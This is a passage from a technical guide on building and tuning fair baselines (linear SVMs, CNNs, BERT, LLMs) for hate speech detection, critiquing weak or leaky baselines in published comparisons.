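The features should include single words, two-word phrases, and runs of three to five characters inside words. Character runs help with misspellings. An SVM trained on whole words treats "immigrants" and the misspelling "imigrants" as unrelated, and it has no weight for the misspelling if it never occurred in training. Counting a space at each end, "imigrants" contains 24 runs of three to five characters and shares 19 of them with the correct spelling, including "migr" and "rants", so most of the weight learned for "immigrants"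 carries over. Even "immigr4nts" shares 15 of its 27 runs. The drawback is that "grant" and "rants" are also words, so some of that weight also applies to posts about research grants.

In *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested word and character features on 5,000 Bengali comments about men, generated by GPT-4.1 for the study. A linear SVM on character runs had the best accuracy of their non-neural models, 91.8%, against 95.8% for a Bengali relative of BERT. Character runs were best for the SVM, logistic regression and random forests, but word features were best for the other four classifiers, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that character features consistently beat word features.

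Each feature then gets a TF-IDF value. Nipu and colleagues use the sublinear version,

value = (1 + ln *tf*) × ln(*N*/*n*),

where *tf* is the number of times the term occurs in the post, and *N* and *n* are the same as before. The logarithm dampens repetition. In "hahahahaha", the run "hah" occurs four times but counts as 2.4. Most words occur only once in a short post, so this setting matters mainly for character runs. It is reasonable to leave it on and not search over it.

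Two settings limit the vocabulary. A minimum document count of 2 drops any term that occurs in only one training post, since such a term mostly helps the model memorise that post. A cap on the number of features keeps the most frequent terms, so it removes rare slurs and odd spellings first. A cap is seldom needed, because each post contains at most a few hundred of the features and a linear SVM can handle several hundred thousand in total.

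### The penalty, the class weights and the threshold

With class weights added, the SVM minimises

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ *k* max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where *k* is the weight of the class that the post belongs to. The other symbols are the same as before.

If *C* is too small, the model barely distinguishes between posts, and if it is too large, the model fits even the mislabelled ones. The best value depends on the data, including the number of training posts. Each extra post adds a term to the sum of errors but leaves the penalty on large weights unchanged, so a *C* that worked on 2,000 posts may be too large for 50,000.

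Without class weights, the SVM can reach a low total error while misclassifying most of a rare class. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn makes the class weight *k* inversely proportional to class size. For hate against everything else in the Davidson data, a mistake on a hateful tweet is weighted 16 times as heavily as a mistake on any other tweet. That ratio can be too high and cause many false alarms, so the square root of the balanced weights, which lowers the ratio to 4, is also worth trying.

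The last choice is the threshold, since the usual cut-off of zero seldom gives the best F1. Suppose a validation set has 100 hateful posts and 900 others. At a threshold of 0, a hypothetical SVM correctly flags 40 hateful posts and wrongly flags 15 others, for a hate-class F1 of 0.52. At −0.3, itflags 58 hateful posts and 45 others, and F1 rises to 0.57. At −0.6, it flags 72 hateful posts and 130 others, and F1 falls to 0.48. The team would choose −0.3 and keep it for the test set. With three or more classes, one adds a separate constant to each class's score before picking the highest.

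Adjusting the decision thresholds can matter more than the choice of n-grams. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, trained linear SVMs on six collections of legal texts. Their simplest version used single words and a *C* of 1. Chalkidis et al. had earlier used phrases of up to three words and searched over *C* and the vocabulary size, but the two versions differed by no more than 2 points on every collection in micro F1, which pools the decisions for all classes before calculating a single F1. Adjusting the thresholds of the simple version raised its macro F1 by up to 12 points.

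The collection closest to social media posts consists of sentences from online terms of service. The sentences average 33 words, and 89% have no label. The simple SVM had a macro F1 of 0.751 on this collection. Class weights raised it to 0.779 and thresholds to 0.799, compared with 0.803 for a tuned BERT. A paper that used the simple SVM as its baseline would have reported a gain of 5 points for BERT instead of less than half a point.

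*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, uses a linear baseline close to the one recommended here. The baseline is logistic regression on single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three to five characters, with tuned thresholds. It reached a macro F1 of 0.868 on the validation data, against 0.911 for a Polish BERT. On a separate dataset, it trailed the BERT by about 3 points of macro F1 (0.462 against 0.496) but by almost 14 points of micro F1 (0.642 against 0.778).

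### A grid of 108 settings

| Setting | Values to try | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Features | one- and two-word phrases; runs of 3–5 characters; both together | 3 |
| Minimum number of posts containing a term | 2, 5 | 2 |
| *C* | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 6 |
| Class weights | none, square root of balanced, balanced | 3 |

This makes 3 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 108 settings. The threshold adds no training time, because one can try every cut-off on a trained model's validation totals. If the best *C* is at either end of the range, the range was too narrow and needs another value or two.

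Nipu and colleagues report that their best SVM trained in 0.09 seconds on an ordinary processor, with 3,600 comments before oversampling. A Davidson training set of 20,000 tweets is five to six times as large, and the tweets are somewhat longer, so a fit should take about a second. Five seconds is a safer guess, because real tweets are harder to separate than synthetic comments and a large *C* slows training. The grid then takes 108 × 5 = 540 seconds, or nine minutes, plus a minute or two to extract the six sets of features. Five-fold cross-validation within the training data would take about 50 minutes. It is worth doing when the validation set has only a hundred or so hateful posts, because the best of 108 settings may then score highest by chance.

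### How a baseline ends up weak or missing

By default, scikit-learn's TF-IDF and linear SVM functions use single words as features, a *C* of 1, no class weights and a decision threshold of zero. The default tokenizer also drops emoji and single letters, so "shouldn't" becomes "shouldn" and "I hate u" loses its "u". The official HatEval baseline was of this kind, and Malik and colleagues added a cap of 10,000 words.

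Removing stop words (very common words such as "the") can make a linear baseline worse. The English stop word list in scikit-learn includes "go", "back", "to", "where", "you" and "from", so "Go back to where you came from" is reduced to "came". Scikit-learn removes these words before it forms phrases, so two-word features can't recover them. Chapagain et al. trained nine transformers for four passes over the data, but they trained their CNN for only one and removed stop words for their linear SVM, so neither baseline shows how well its method can perform.

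Copying a score from an earlier paper can weaken a baseline, just as poor tuning can. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) took the scores of a TF-IDF logistic regression from another paper and ran a TF-IDF SVM themselves. On medical abstracts, the copied accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 67.4% for the SVM. On two collections of Reuters news, the copied scores were 4 points lower than the SVM's. The two methods usually perform about equally well, so most of the difference probably comes from the setup.

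The latest version of this survey, which covers methods published up to May 2026, finds that recent papers have "largely ignored" SVMs, logistic regression and simple networks on word counts. It gives no percentage, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The omission affects conclusions about newer methods. For example, TextGCN, a 2019 network that connects words and documents in a graph, inspired many successors. But when neither model has access to the test documents during training, an SVM on single words beats TextGCN on all five of the survey's single-label datasets, by 2 to 11 points.

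Hate speech papers leave out linear models too. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) compares six pretrained models that turn a post into a vector, each followed by boosted trees or an anomaly detector. It does not include a TF-IDF model. Its review of earlier work cites Badjatiya and colleagues' result that a recurrent network with boosted trees clearly outperformed n-gram methods on 16,000 tweets. Arango and colleagues had traced that result to leakage seven years earlier.

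### Beating an older score of 0.756

Abusaqer and colleagues write that all their traditional models beat the best one in an earlier study, an SVM with an F1 of 0.756, by more than 10%. The earlier study is Shawkat, Saquer and Shatnawi (2024), *Evaluation of Different Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques*, which shares two authors with the new one. The new SVM has an F1 of 0.895, 14 points higher. The weakest of the eleven new models is only 8.5 points higher, so the claim holds for all of them only as a relative percentage. Better tuning is one plausible explanation for the improvement.

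But the 0.756 comes from a study of three separate datasets, while the 0.895 is for the 48,049 combined posts. In the combined data, 83% of the Davidson tweets are in the hateful class, compared with 31% of the other posts. A program that flags every Davidson tweet and nothing else would find 20,620 of the 27,761 hateful posts and wrongly flag 4,163 others. Its F1 would be 0.785, 3 points above the old SVM's. A text classifier can learn some of this shortcut because every Davidson tweet contains a term from the hate speech lexicon.

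Abusaqer and colleagues also give the SVM's scores on the separate datasets, which are a better comparison:

| Dataset | Published F1 | F1 for the hateful class | Always answering "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.884 | 0.69 (inferred) | 0.49 |
| Insult comments | 0.561 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Davidson, hate and offensive merged | 0.972 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The published Waseem score is for the non-hateful class, as are the study's scores for the other models. For hateful posts, the new SVM scores below 0.756 on two of the three datasets. On the third, Davidson, it scores far above 0.756, but a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.91 there.

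Abusaqer and colleagues do not state which dataset the old SVM's F1 of 0.756 comes from or how it was averaged. Labeling every tweet in the merged Davidson data hateful also gives a weighted F1 of 0.756. This may be a coincidence, but if the SVM did label nearly everything hateful, any working classifier would beat it.

Comparing the new SVM with a different older score would have reversed the conclusion. *Evaluation of Different ML and Text Processing Techniques for Hate Speech Detection* (Shawkat, Simpson and Saquer, 2022) reports an F1 of at least 0.939 for SVMs and logistic regression on three datasets, using phrases of up to three words and oversampling the rarer class. The new SVM scores 4 points lower. Random forests did best in the 2022 study, with at least 0.96. They memorise training posts easily, so the high scores may come from copies of those posts in the test set, though testing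 on artificially balanced classes could also raise F1. The 2024 score was probably obtained without oversampling, since *Evaluation of Different Machine Learning, Deep Learning and Text Processing Techniques* (Shawkat, 2023) reports the same BERT scores and describes the datasets as imbalanced.

None of these scores is evidence that the new SVM was better tuned.

### Using the linear model to check BERT

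A linear SVM has few settings and seldom fails outright, so it can also reveal mistakes in a more complicated model. Lin and colleagues ran BERT on their six legal collections, with a search over the learning rate and two other settings. It scored below the simplest SVM on four of them. These are the micro F1 scores:

| Collection | Average words per text | Linear SVM | BERT | BERT on segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
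| European human rights cases, violations found | 1,662 | 0.640 | 0.619 | 0.702 |
| European human rights cases, violations alleged | 1,662 | 0.728 | 0.698 | 0.788 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.708 |
| EU laws | 1,204 | 0.720 | 0.708 | – |
| Contract provisions | 113 | 0.864 | 0.870 | – |
| Terms of service | 33 | 0.949 | 0.954 | – |

The problem was document length. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software dropped everything after that without an error message. The SVM has no such limit. BERT lost on exactly the four collections whose texts average more than 1,000 words.

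Lin and colleagues found the cause by comparing their setup with that of Chalkidis et al., whose BERT had done much better on the human rights cases. Chalkidis et al. had split each document into 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, run BERT on each one, and combined the results with a small transformer. When Lin and colleagues did the same, BERT gained 8 to 9 points on the human rights cases and overtook the SVM. On the Supreme Court opinions it gained less than 4 points and still trailed the SVM by 7, so truncation does not explain the whole gap there.

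Tweets are far shorter than 512 tokens, so this fault is unlikely in hate speech detection, but the same check can expose others. Huang and colleagues' BERT scored 26 points below logistic regression, which should have prompted a search for the error. Scherp and colleagues list BERT scores from Yin et al., who proposed a graph-based classifier. These scores are lower than the single-word SVM's on all four datasets where both models have scores, and Scherp and colleagues suspect a badly chosen learning rate.

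BERT can score slightly below a linear model even when nothing is broken. On TRAC, the stacked SVM beat a properly tuned BERT by 1.4 points. But if BERT is several points behind after training on thousands of posts, then before publishing the result the team should check for truncated text, mixed-up labels and a model that gives nearly every post the same answer.

### Posts that a linear model gets wrong

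An SVM that uses only single words as features gives "Women should obey men" and "Men should obey women" the same score, because both sentences contain the same words. With two-word phrases as features, it can distinguish them, but only if phrases such as "obey men" occurred often enough in the training data.

A model that adds up word weights also can't fit some combinations of labels. Suppose annotators label "I hate immigrants" and "I love racists" as hateful, and "I love immigrants" and "I hate racists" as harmless. The total for each hateful post must be above zero and the total for each harmless post below zero, so the hateful pair must have a higher combined total than the harmless pair. But both pairs contain the same words the same number of times, so their combined totals are equal, and no set of weights can get all four posts right. This argument ignores the rescaling of posts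 to equal length. Adding the phrase "hate immigrants" as a feature solves the problem, but the phrase doesn't occur in "I hate all these immigrants".

Negation is also hard for a linear model to capture when the words involved are far apart. In "I don't believe that people who come here from abroad are vermin", no short phrase contains both "don't" and "vermin". Sarcasm such as "Great, another woman driver" contains no hostile word, so a model must have learned the stereotype to recognize the hostility. BERT has a better chance with such posts because it can use the whole sentence and has been pretrained on a lot of text, but it may still misclassify them.

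The survey by Scherp and colleagues gives an idea of how much this costs. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Average tokens | SVM, single words | SVM, word trigrams | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 551 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 119 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 126 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 285 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
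| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 25 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 86.6 |

BERT scores 0.5 to 4 points higher than the better SVM on topic classification and 9 points higher on movie reviews. The SVMs all used *C* = 1, so tuning might narrow these gaps. On Reddit comments labelled for emotions, BERT scores 14 points higher than a simple network on TF-IDF features. Hate speech detection depends partly on topic, since some words are strong clues by themselves, and partly on attitude. The movie reviews and Reddit comments are the closer comparison for attitude.

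Word order probably accounts for less than half of the gap on movie reviews. CNNs also use word order, at least within a few words, and start from pretrained word vectors, but their published accuracies are only 77.8% to 81.5%. Most of BERT's remaining lead presumably comes from its much more extensive pretraining, which tuning a linear model cannot replace.

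## Tuning the CNN and BERT, and using BERT as a baseline

Neural baselines need tuning even more than linear ones, because a badly chosen learning rate can make a neural network give every post the same label, while a badly chosen *C* usually lowers a linear SVM's score by a few points. Neural baselines often get less tuning, however, because one BERT run takes as long as dozens of SVM fits.

### Settings for a CNN

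| Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Word vectors | pretrained on tweets; either fixed or adjusted during training |
| Filter heights | single heights from 1 to 10 words, then several near the best one |
| Filters per height | 100 to 600 |
| Dropout | 0 to 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Stopping point | when validation macro F1 has not risen for about five passes |

The ranges for filters and dropout follow the advice in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*. The other ranges follow common practice.

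The word vectors are worth checking before any training. If a large share of the words in the posts have no vector, as happened with one of Gröndahl and colleagues' CNNs, no other setting will make up for it. Adjusting the vectors during training fits them to how words are used in a particular dataset, but it changes only the vectors of words in the training posts. If a word occurs there and its synonym doesn't, the synonym's vector stays the same, and the network may no longer treat the two words alike. With only a few thousand posts, fixed vectors can be safer.

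Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the output can't depend on any single filter. The stopping point also matters, because a CNN memorises its training posts if it trains for too long and hardly learns its filters if it trains too briefly.

How long a CNN needs to train depends on its learning rate. Most teams train with Adam, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. With 20,000 tweets in batches of 32, one pass takes 625 steps and ten passes take 6,250. Over ten passes, a weight can move about 6 in total at a learning rate of 0.001, but only 0.125 at 0.00002, the rate Malik and colleagues used for their CNN. With batches of 256, the largest size they list, it can move less than 0.02 at that lower rate. The random starting weights typically lie between about −0.1 and 0.1, so at this learning rate some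 filters would still be close to their starting values after ten passes.

Published CNN scores vary accordingly. The weakest CNN that Scherp and colleagues list for movie reviews is almost 4 points behind the best. The same CNN scored 58.4% on medical abstracts, 9 points below their SVM on single words, and 87.6% on Reuters news with 52 topics, 7 points below the SVM. A new model could beat this CNN by 7 points on both datasets and still be no better than the SVM.

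### Settings for BERT

| Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 16 or 32 |
| Passes over the data | 2 to 4, or up to 10 for small datasets |
| Maximum length | 64 to 128 pieces of words for tweets |
| Seed | several, with the average reported |

The learning rate usually matters most. If it is too high, the first few hundred steps overwrite much of what BERT learned in pretraining, and the model may end up giving every input the same answer. If it is too low, the new output layer stays close to its random starting weights. The best value also differs between transformers of the same family. Scherp and colleagues settled on 0.00001 for the large version of BERT, 0.00002 for DeBERTa, 0.00004 for RoBERTa and 0.000045 for DistilBERT. Giving every model the same learning rate therefore favours whichever model that rate suits.

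The number of passes also affects the learning rate, which most teams lower steadily to zero over the planned training time. A three-pass run therefore differs from the first three passes of a ten-pass run, in which the rate is still high, so each planned length needs its own run.

BERT's developers suggest three learning rates, two batch sizes and three training lengths, which makes 18 combinations. If a run on 20,000 tweets takes five minutes, the whole search takes an hour and a half.

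A quick count of how many training posts exceed the maximum length is enough to set it. BERT's tokenizer splits a hashtag such as #LockThemAllUp into several pieces, so a tweet can have many more pieces than words. Class weights and thresholds also need tuning. If a team tunes the SVM's threshold and leaves BERT's at 0.5, the comparison favours the SVM. The seed should not be tuned, because picking the best one only selects for luck, as the next section discusses.

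### Why BERT needs the whole sentence

BERT's pretraining text included punctuation, ordinary spelling and stop words, and the vectors it computes depend on them. Removing stop words turns both "Women should not vote" and "Women should vote" into "women vote". An SVM that uses single words as features loses only a few weak ones this way, but BERT loses the grammar that was its main advantage. This is a likely reason why Abusaqer and colleagues' heavy cleaning lowered BERT's score but left their SVM's almost unchanged.

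Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, removed hashtags, numbers and all punctuation before training. (This Malik is not the lead author of the 14-model comparison.) Removing hashtags can make hate much harder to detect. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, reprint a hateful HatEval tweet that reads "And people still want to let them all in?!?", followed by five hashtags, including #LockThemAllUp and #SendThemBack. Without the hashtags, the tweet contains hardly any sign of hate, and no model could be expected to find it.

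The light preprocessing recommended for the SVM also suits BERT, except possibly for emoji. The original BERT vocabulary lacks most emoji, and the missing ones all become the same unknown symbol, so replacing them with short words can preserve information.

### An equal tuning budget

An equal tuning budget can mean the same number of settings for each model or the same computing time. If an SVM fit takes five seconds and a BERT run takes five minutes, the time needed for 18 BERT runs would allow 1,080 SVM fits. Because the SVM is so fast to fit, it makes little sense to limit it to 18 settings too. The 108-setting grid from the previous section takes less time than two BERT runs.

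Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good a model is likely to be after a given amount of tuning. A team draws *N* random settings from a fixed range, trains the model with each, and sorts the validation scores from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ with *n* = *N*. The expected best score after *n* trials is then

E(*n*) = Σ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ],

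where the sum runs over all *N* scores. The term (*i*/*N*)ⁿ is the probability that *n* random draws from the list are all at or below the *i*-th score. Subtracting the probability that they are all below it leaves the probability that the *i*-th score is the best of the *n*. (If two scores are equal, the formula still works.)

Take invented validation scores for five random settings of each model:

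| Model | Macro F1, sorted |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.74, 0.80 |
| CNN | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 |

For two trials, the five probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. BERT's expected best score is therefore (0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.70 × 5 + 0.74 × 7 + 0.80 × 9)/25 = 0.723. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Trials | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
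| 2 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 0.736 |

The CNN is the better choice with one or two trials, and BERT is better with three or more. If a team gives its own CNN five trials and BERT only one, it can expect to report a 9-point lead for the CNN. With five trials each, BERT would lead by 4 points.

The formula assumes that the same setting can be drawn twice, which is why the five-trial score for BERT is 0.776 and not 0.80. The result also depends on the range from which settings are drawn. If the team had drawn BERT's learning rates only from the usual values, the score of 0.40 might never have occurred. The formula does not apply to tuning by hand, where each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. A reasonable minimum is to give the baseline as many trials as the new model, and to continue until more trials hardly raise its expected best score.

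### The same BERT, 13 points apart

Scherp and colleagues collected the accuracies that different teams had published for the same version of BERT on the same datasets, and added their own runs. On medical abstracts, the highest and lowest accuracies differ by 13 points.

| BERT run | Learning rate | Medical abstracts | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey's second setting | 0.000035 | 73.5 | 86.9 |
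| The survey's first setting | 0.00005 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| Earlier paper A | 0.00001 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
| Earlier paper B (special preprocessing) | 0.00002 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
| Earlier paper C | 0.00001 | 68.7 | 85.9 |
| Earlier paper D | 0.00005 | 65.7 | – |
| Yin et al. (special preprocessing) | not given | 60.5 | 76.1 |

Scherp and colleagues varied the learning rate while keeping the preprocessing and batch size the same. Lowering BERT's rate from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised its accuracy by 2 points on medical abstracts and by 1 point on Reuters news with 52 topics, but hardly changed it on the other three datasets. Lowering DistilBERT's rate even less, from 0.00005 to 0.000045, raised its accuracy on medical abstracts by 2.6 points.

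The learning rate explains only part of the spread, though. The survey's first setting and paper D used the same rate, but their results differ by almost 6 points. Two teams' RoBERTa scores at the same rate differ by 3 points on newsgroup posts and more than 4 on medical abstracts. The number of passes, the batch size and the software could all contribute. A paper that reports only its learning rate therefore doesn't give enough information to repeat its baseline.

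These datasets test general text classification, not hate speech detection. The medical abstracts are much longer than tweets and have far more labels, which probably makes BERT harder to train on them. On the movie reviews, which are the closer comparison, every team except Yin et al. got between 85.7% and 86.9%. This suggests that ordinary differences in setup lower BERT's score on short texts by about one percentage point, while a run that goes wrong lowers it by ten.

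### How an undertuned BERT flatters its successors

Yin et al. used their low BERT scores as the baseline for their graph-based classifier. These are the accuracies beside those of a better-tuned BERT:

| Dataset | Graph classifier | BERT, as Yin et al. ran it | BERT, learning rate 0.000035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 98.2 | 96.8 | 98.2 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 95.8 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
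| Medical abstracts | 71.8 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| Movie reviews | 80.3 | 76.1 | 86.9 |

The new classifier outperforms the paper's own BERT on all four datasets, by up to 11 points, but it ties with the better-tuned BERT on one dataset and loses to it on the other three.

Even careful researchers can slightly underestimate the baseline. The survey's main comparison lists BERT at 71.5% on medical abstracts, behind the graph network MHGAT at 72.9%. With the survey's second learning rate, BERT scores 73.5%, which puts it ahead of MHGAT.

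Scherp and colleagues conclude that BERT baselines are "often undertuned", perhaps by accident. They also object to dropping BERT from a comparison once another model has beaten it by a small margin, because readers then can't tell whether the newest model is much better than BERT or only slightly better.

Hate speech research also has an example of a failed transformer baseline. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models with one shared set of hyperparameters. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the far-right network Gab, BERT had an AUC of 0.866, RoBERTa 0.873 and DeBERTa 0.149. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a score this low means that DeBERTa separated the classes well but gave the harmless posts higher scores. Reversing its outputs would give 0.851, close to the other two, so swapped labels seem a more likely cause than the learning rate. DeBERTa also trailed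 BERT by 11 points on a second dataset and 23 on a third, but its AUC there was above 0.5, so poor training is the more plausible explanation.

This failure also distorts a measure of robustness in the same study, which divides a model's AUC on other datasets by its AUC on its own dataset. DeBERTa's AUC on its own dataset is so low that its average ratio is 194%, the highest in the HateXplain experiment.

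### What extra layers add to BERT

Many recent models are hybrids, which put a CNN or a recurrent network on top of BERT. The proper baseline for a hybrid is the same BERT with a plain output layer and the same tuning budget, because any other comparison mixes the effect of BERT with the effect of the extra layers. Malik and colleagues ran this comparison, using one ordinary layer before the output as the plain version:

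| Macro F1 | BERT with a CNN | BERT with a plain layer |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Founta | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Racism and sexism tweets | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The CNN raises the score by 2 points on one dataset, lowers it by 1 on another and makes no difference on the third. Its effect is just as inconsistent with the three other transformers in the study. On Founta, it lowers the score for two of them by 1 or 2 points and raises it by 1 for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. On the racism and sexism tweets, it raises ALBERT's score from 0.85 to 0.90. A team that tested only that last combination could have reported a 5-point gain for the hybrid design.

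Zia and Malik combine DistilBERT with a recurrent network that reads the post in both directions and an attention layer that weights the words. They compare this model with scores from earlier papers. For the Davidson data, these scores come from two combinations of CNNs and recurrent networks and one of RoBERTa with boosted trees. They give no score on this dataset for DistilBERT with a plain output layer, so the comparison can't show whether the recurrent network and attention layer help. They list three values for each of five settings of their own model, or up to 243 combinations. But the learning rates were 0.00002, 0.002 and 0.02, and the last two are far too high for DistilBERT.

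Their tests of individual components are more informative. With hate and offensive merged into one class, these are the F1 scores on the Davidson data:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT and one recurrent layer | 0.937 |
| The same, plus a shortcut connection | 0.937 |
| Two recurrent layers, shortcut and attention | 0.929 |
| One recurrent layer, shortcut, attention and SMOTE | 0.968 |

SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between the feature values of a real example and those of a similar one. Attention is used only in combination with a second recurrent layer or SMOTE, so its own effect is unknown, but the large gain occurs with SMOTE.

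That gain probably comes from the test set. The merged Davidson data has 4,163 non-hateful tweets, so a 15% test set should contain about 624 of them, but Zia and Malik's test results include 3,495. Their three-class results include 2,872 hateful test tweets, twice as many as the whole dataset contains. The three-class test set has 8,595 posts, close to the 8,636 that a 15% split would give if every class were first oversampled to the size of the largest. This suggests that they applied SMOTE before the split, which leaks information in much the same way as the copied posts in Agrawal and Awekar's experiment.

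The three-class results are also inconsistent. The errors listed for the hate class alone total 1,948, so accuracy can be at most 77%, but the reported accuracy is 96%.

Without SMOTE, the hybrid's F1 is about 0.937. Abusaqer and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.968 on the same merged labels, and flagging every tweet would give 0.91. The splits differ, but these scores provide no evidence that the hybrid is better than a linear model.

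### Large language models against BERT

A large language model can classify posts zero-shot, using a prompt that describes the task but includes no labelled examples, or it can be fine-tuned on labelled posts, as BERT is. Most teams fine-tune large models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

Girón and colleagues tested both methods with eight models of 1 to 27 billion weights, compared with about 0.1 billion for BERT. The table gives the AUC on three datasets:

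| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | Large models, fine-tuned | Large models, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.894–0.914 | 0.599–0.696 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.911–0.928 | 0.534–0.662 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.890 | 0.922–0.950 | 0.726–0.815 |

Every fine-tuned large model scores higher than both BERT and RoBERTa, and every zero-shot model scores lower than both. The fine-tuned models' lead over BERT is only 3 to 5 points on the first dataset, but it grows on new data. When the models trained on Measuring Hate Speech are tested on four other datasets, BERT's average AUC is 0.742 and the large models' averages are between 0.851 and 0.910. The one exception is Mistral-24B, which has the highest average in that test but averages 0.658 after training on HateXplain, below BERT's 0.688.

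The shared hyperparameters make the size of these leads uncertain. The learning rate of 0.00002 is normal for BERT but low for LoRA, so tuning might have improved the results of either.

In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences. They trained six models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, on four datasets with default settings and a single seed. The macro F1 of gpt-oss-20b was 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than RoBERTa's. On the dataset with the most indirect hate, DeBERTa and the older Gemma-7B both scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-20b.

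Nge and colleagues' linear baseline looks much weaker, with a macro F1 of 0.558 on Stormfront compared with 0.815 for gpt-oss-20b. But its accuracy of 89.7% is barely above the 89.1% it would get by labeling every sentence as not hateful, so it flagged very few sentences, and a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap. With artificially varied training sentences added, its accuracy rose to 98.2%, well above that of the unaugmented gpt-oss-20b. They describe using cross-validation for the linear model. If they created the variants before dividing the data into folds, near-copies of the same sentences would have ended up in both the training and test data.

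### One model for 36 datasets

Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion weights, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. They tested the resulting model, HIPPO, on 17 tasks. Its average score was 70.3, compared with 68.5 for the best published system on each task and 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT5-mini with a prompt.

The average hides large differences between tasks. HIPPO leads the published systems by 10 to 30 points on four tasks but trails them by an average of 3.6 on the other 13. On HateXplain, a published BERT scores 69.9 and HIPPO 69.5. The four large leads might be real, but the scores they are measured against come from earlier papers, three for BERT and one for an ensemble of DistilBERTs. Edman and colleagues did not train a BERT themselves, so it is unclear how much a well-tuned one would shrink these leads.

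They did measure how much the labelled examples contribute. Qwen3 averages 50.4 with a prompt alone. Training on the other datasets, but not the one under test, raises this to 56.4, and adding that dataset's own training posts raises it to 70.3. Most of the gain therefore comes from posts labelled by the same people under the same rules. Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned BERT is uneven because BERT is trained on thousands of examples of the labelling rule, while the prompted model was given neither examples nor the annotators' guidelines.

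HatEval is the exception, and it is consistent with this explanation. On its main task, GPT5-mini scores 66.8 with a prompt, ten points more than HIPPO, and the original Qwen3 also does slightly better than HIPPO. HatEval's training tweets do not represent its test tweets well, as the 2019 participants discovered, so a model that never trained on the training tweets has an advantage.

GPT5-mini and the open models in these studies are much less capable than the strongest language models of late 2026, so their zero-shot scores are poor evidence of what a current model could do with a carefully written prompt.

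### A Danish BERT with an F1 of 0.39

Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared three versions of BERT with four large language models on 3,289 Danish comments from Facebook and Reddit, 13% of them offensive. The best fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.39 for the offensive class. The best large model reached 0.45 with a prompt alone and 0.62 after fine-tuning.

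There are several reasons to think that the BERT baseline was weak:

- A logistic regression from 2020 had an F1 of 0.48 for the same class, on a different split of a slightly larger release. A BERT that trails a linear model by 9 points probably has a problem.
- Flagging every comment would give an F1 of 0.23, which is exactly what one of the three BERTs scored.
- The team trained BERT with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, a normal value for training all of BERT's weights. They gave the large models, also trained with LoRA, a rate ten times as high.
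- Some BERT runs collapsed to a nearly constant answer. The team repeated these up to five times and kept the attempt with the best test score, so even 0.39 may be too high for this setup.

The scores of the large models are also too favourable, because Adl Zarabi and colleagues tried eleven prompts on each of the four models and highlighted the best of the 44 results. The test set has only about 43 offensive comments, so some of these results will be high by luck. Only three of the 44 fine-tuned results are above 0.39. With the question the team used in training, the four fine-tuned models scored 0.00, 0.00, 0.24 and 0.33, all below the best BERT.

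Like any other hyperparameter, a prompt should be chosen on the validation set. Adl Zarabi and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how the models would compare with equal tuning effort. Their results show that some combinations of model and prompt beat a weak BERT in Danish, but not that large language models in general beat BERT.

### Test posts in the pretraining data

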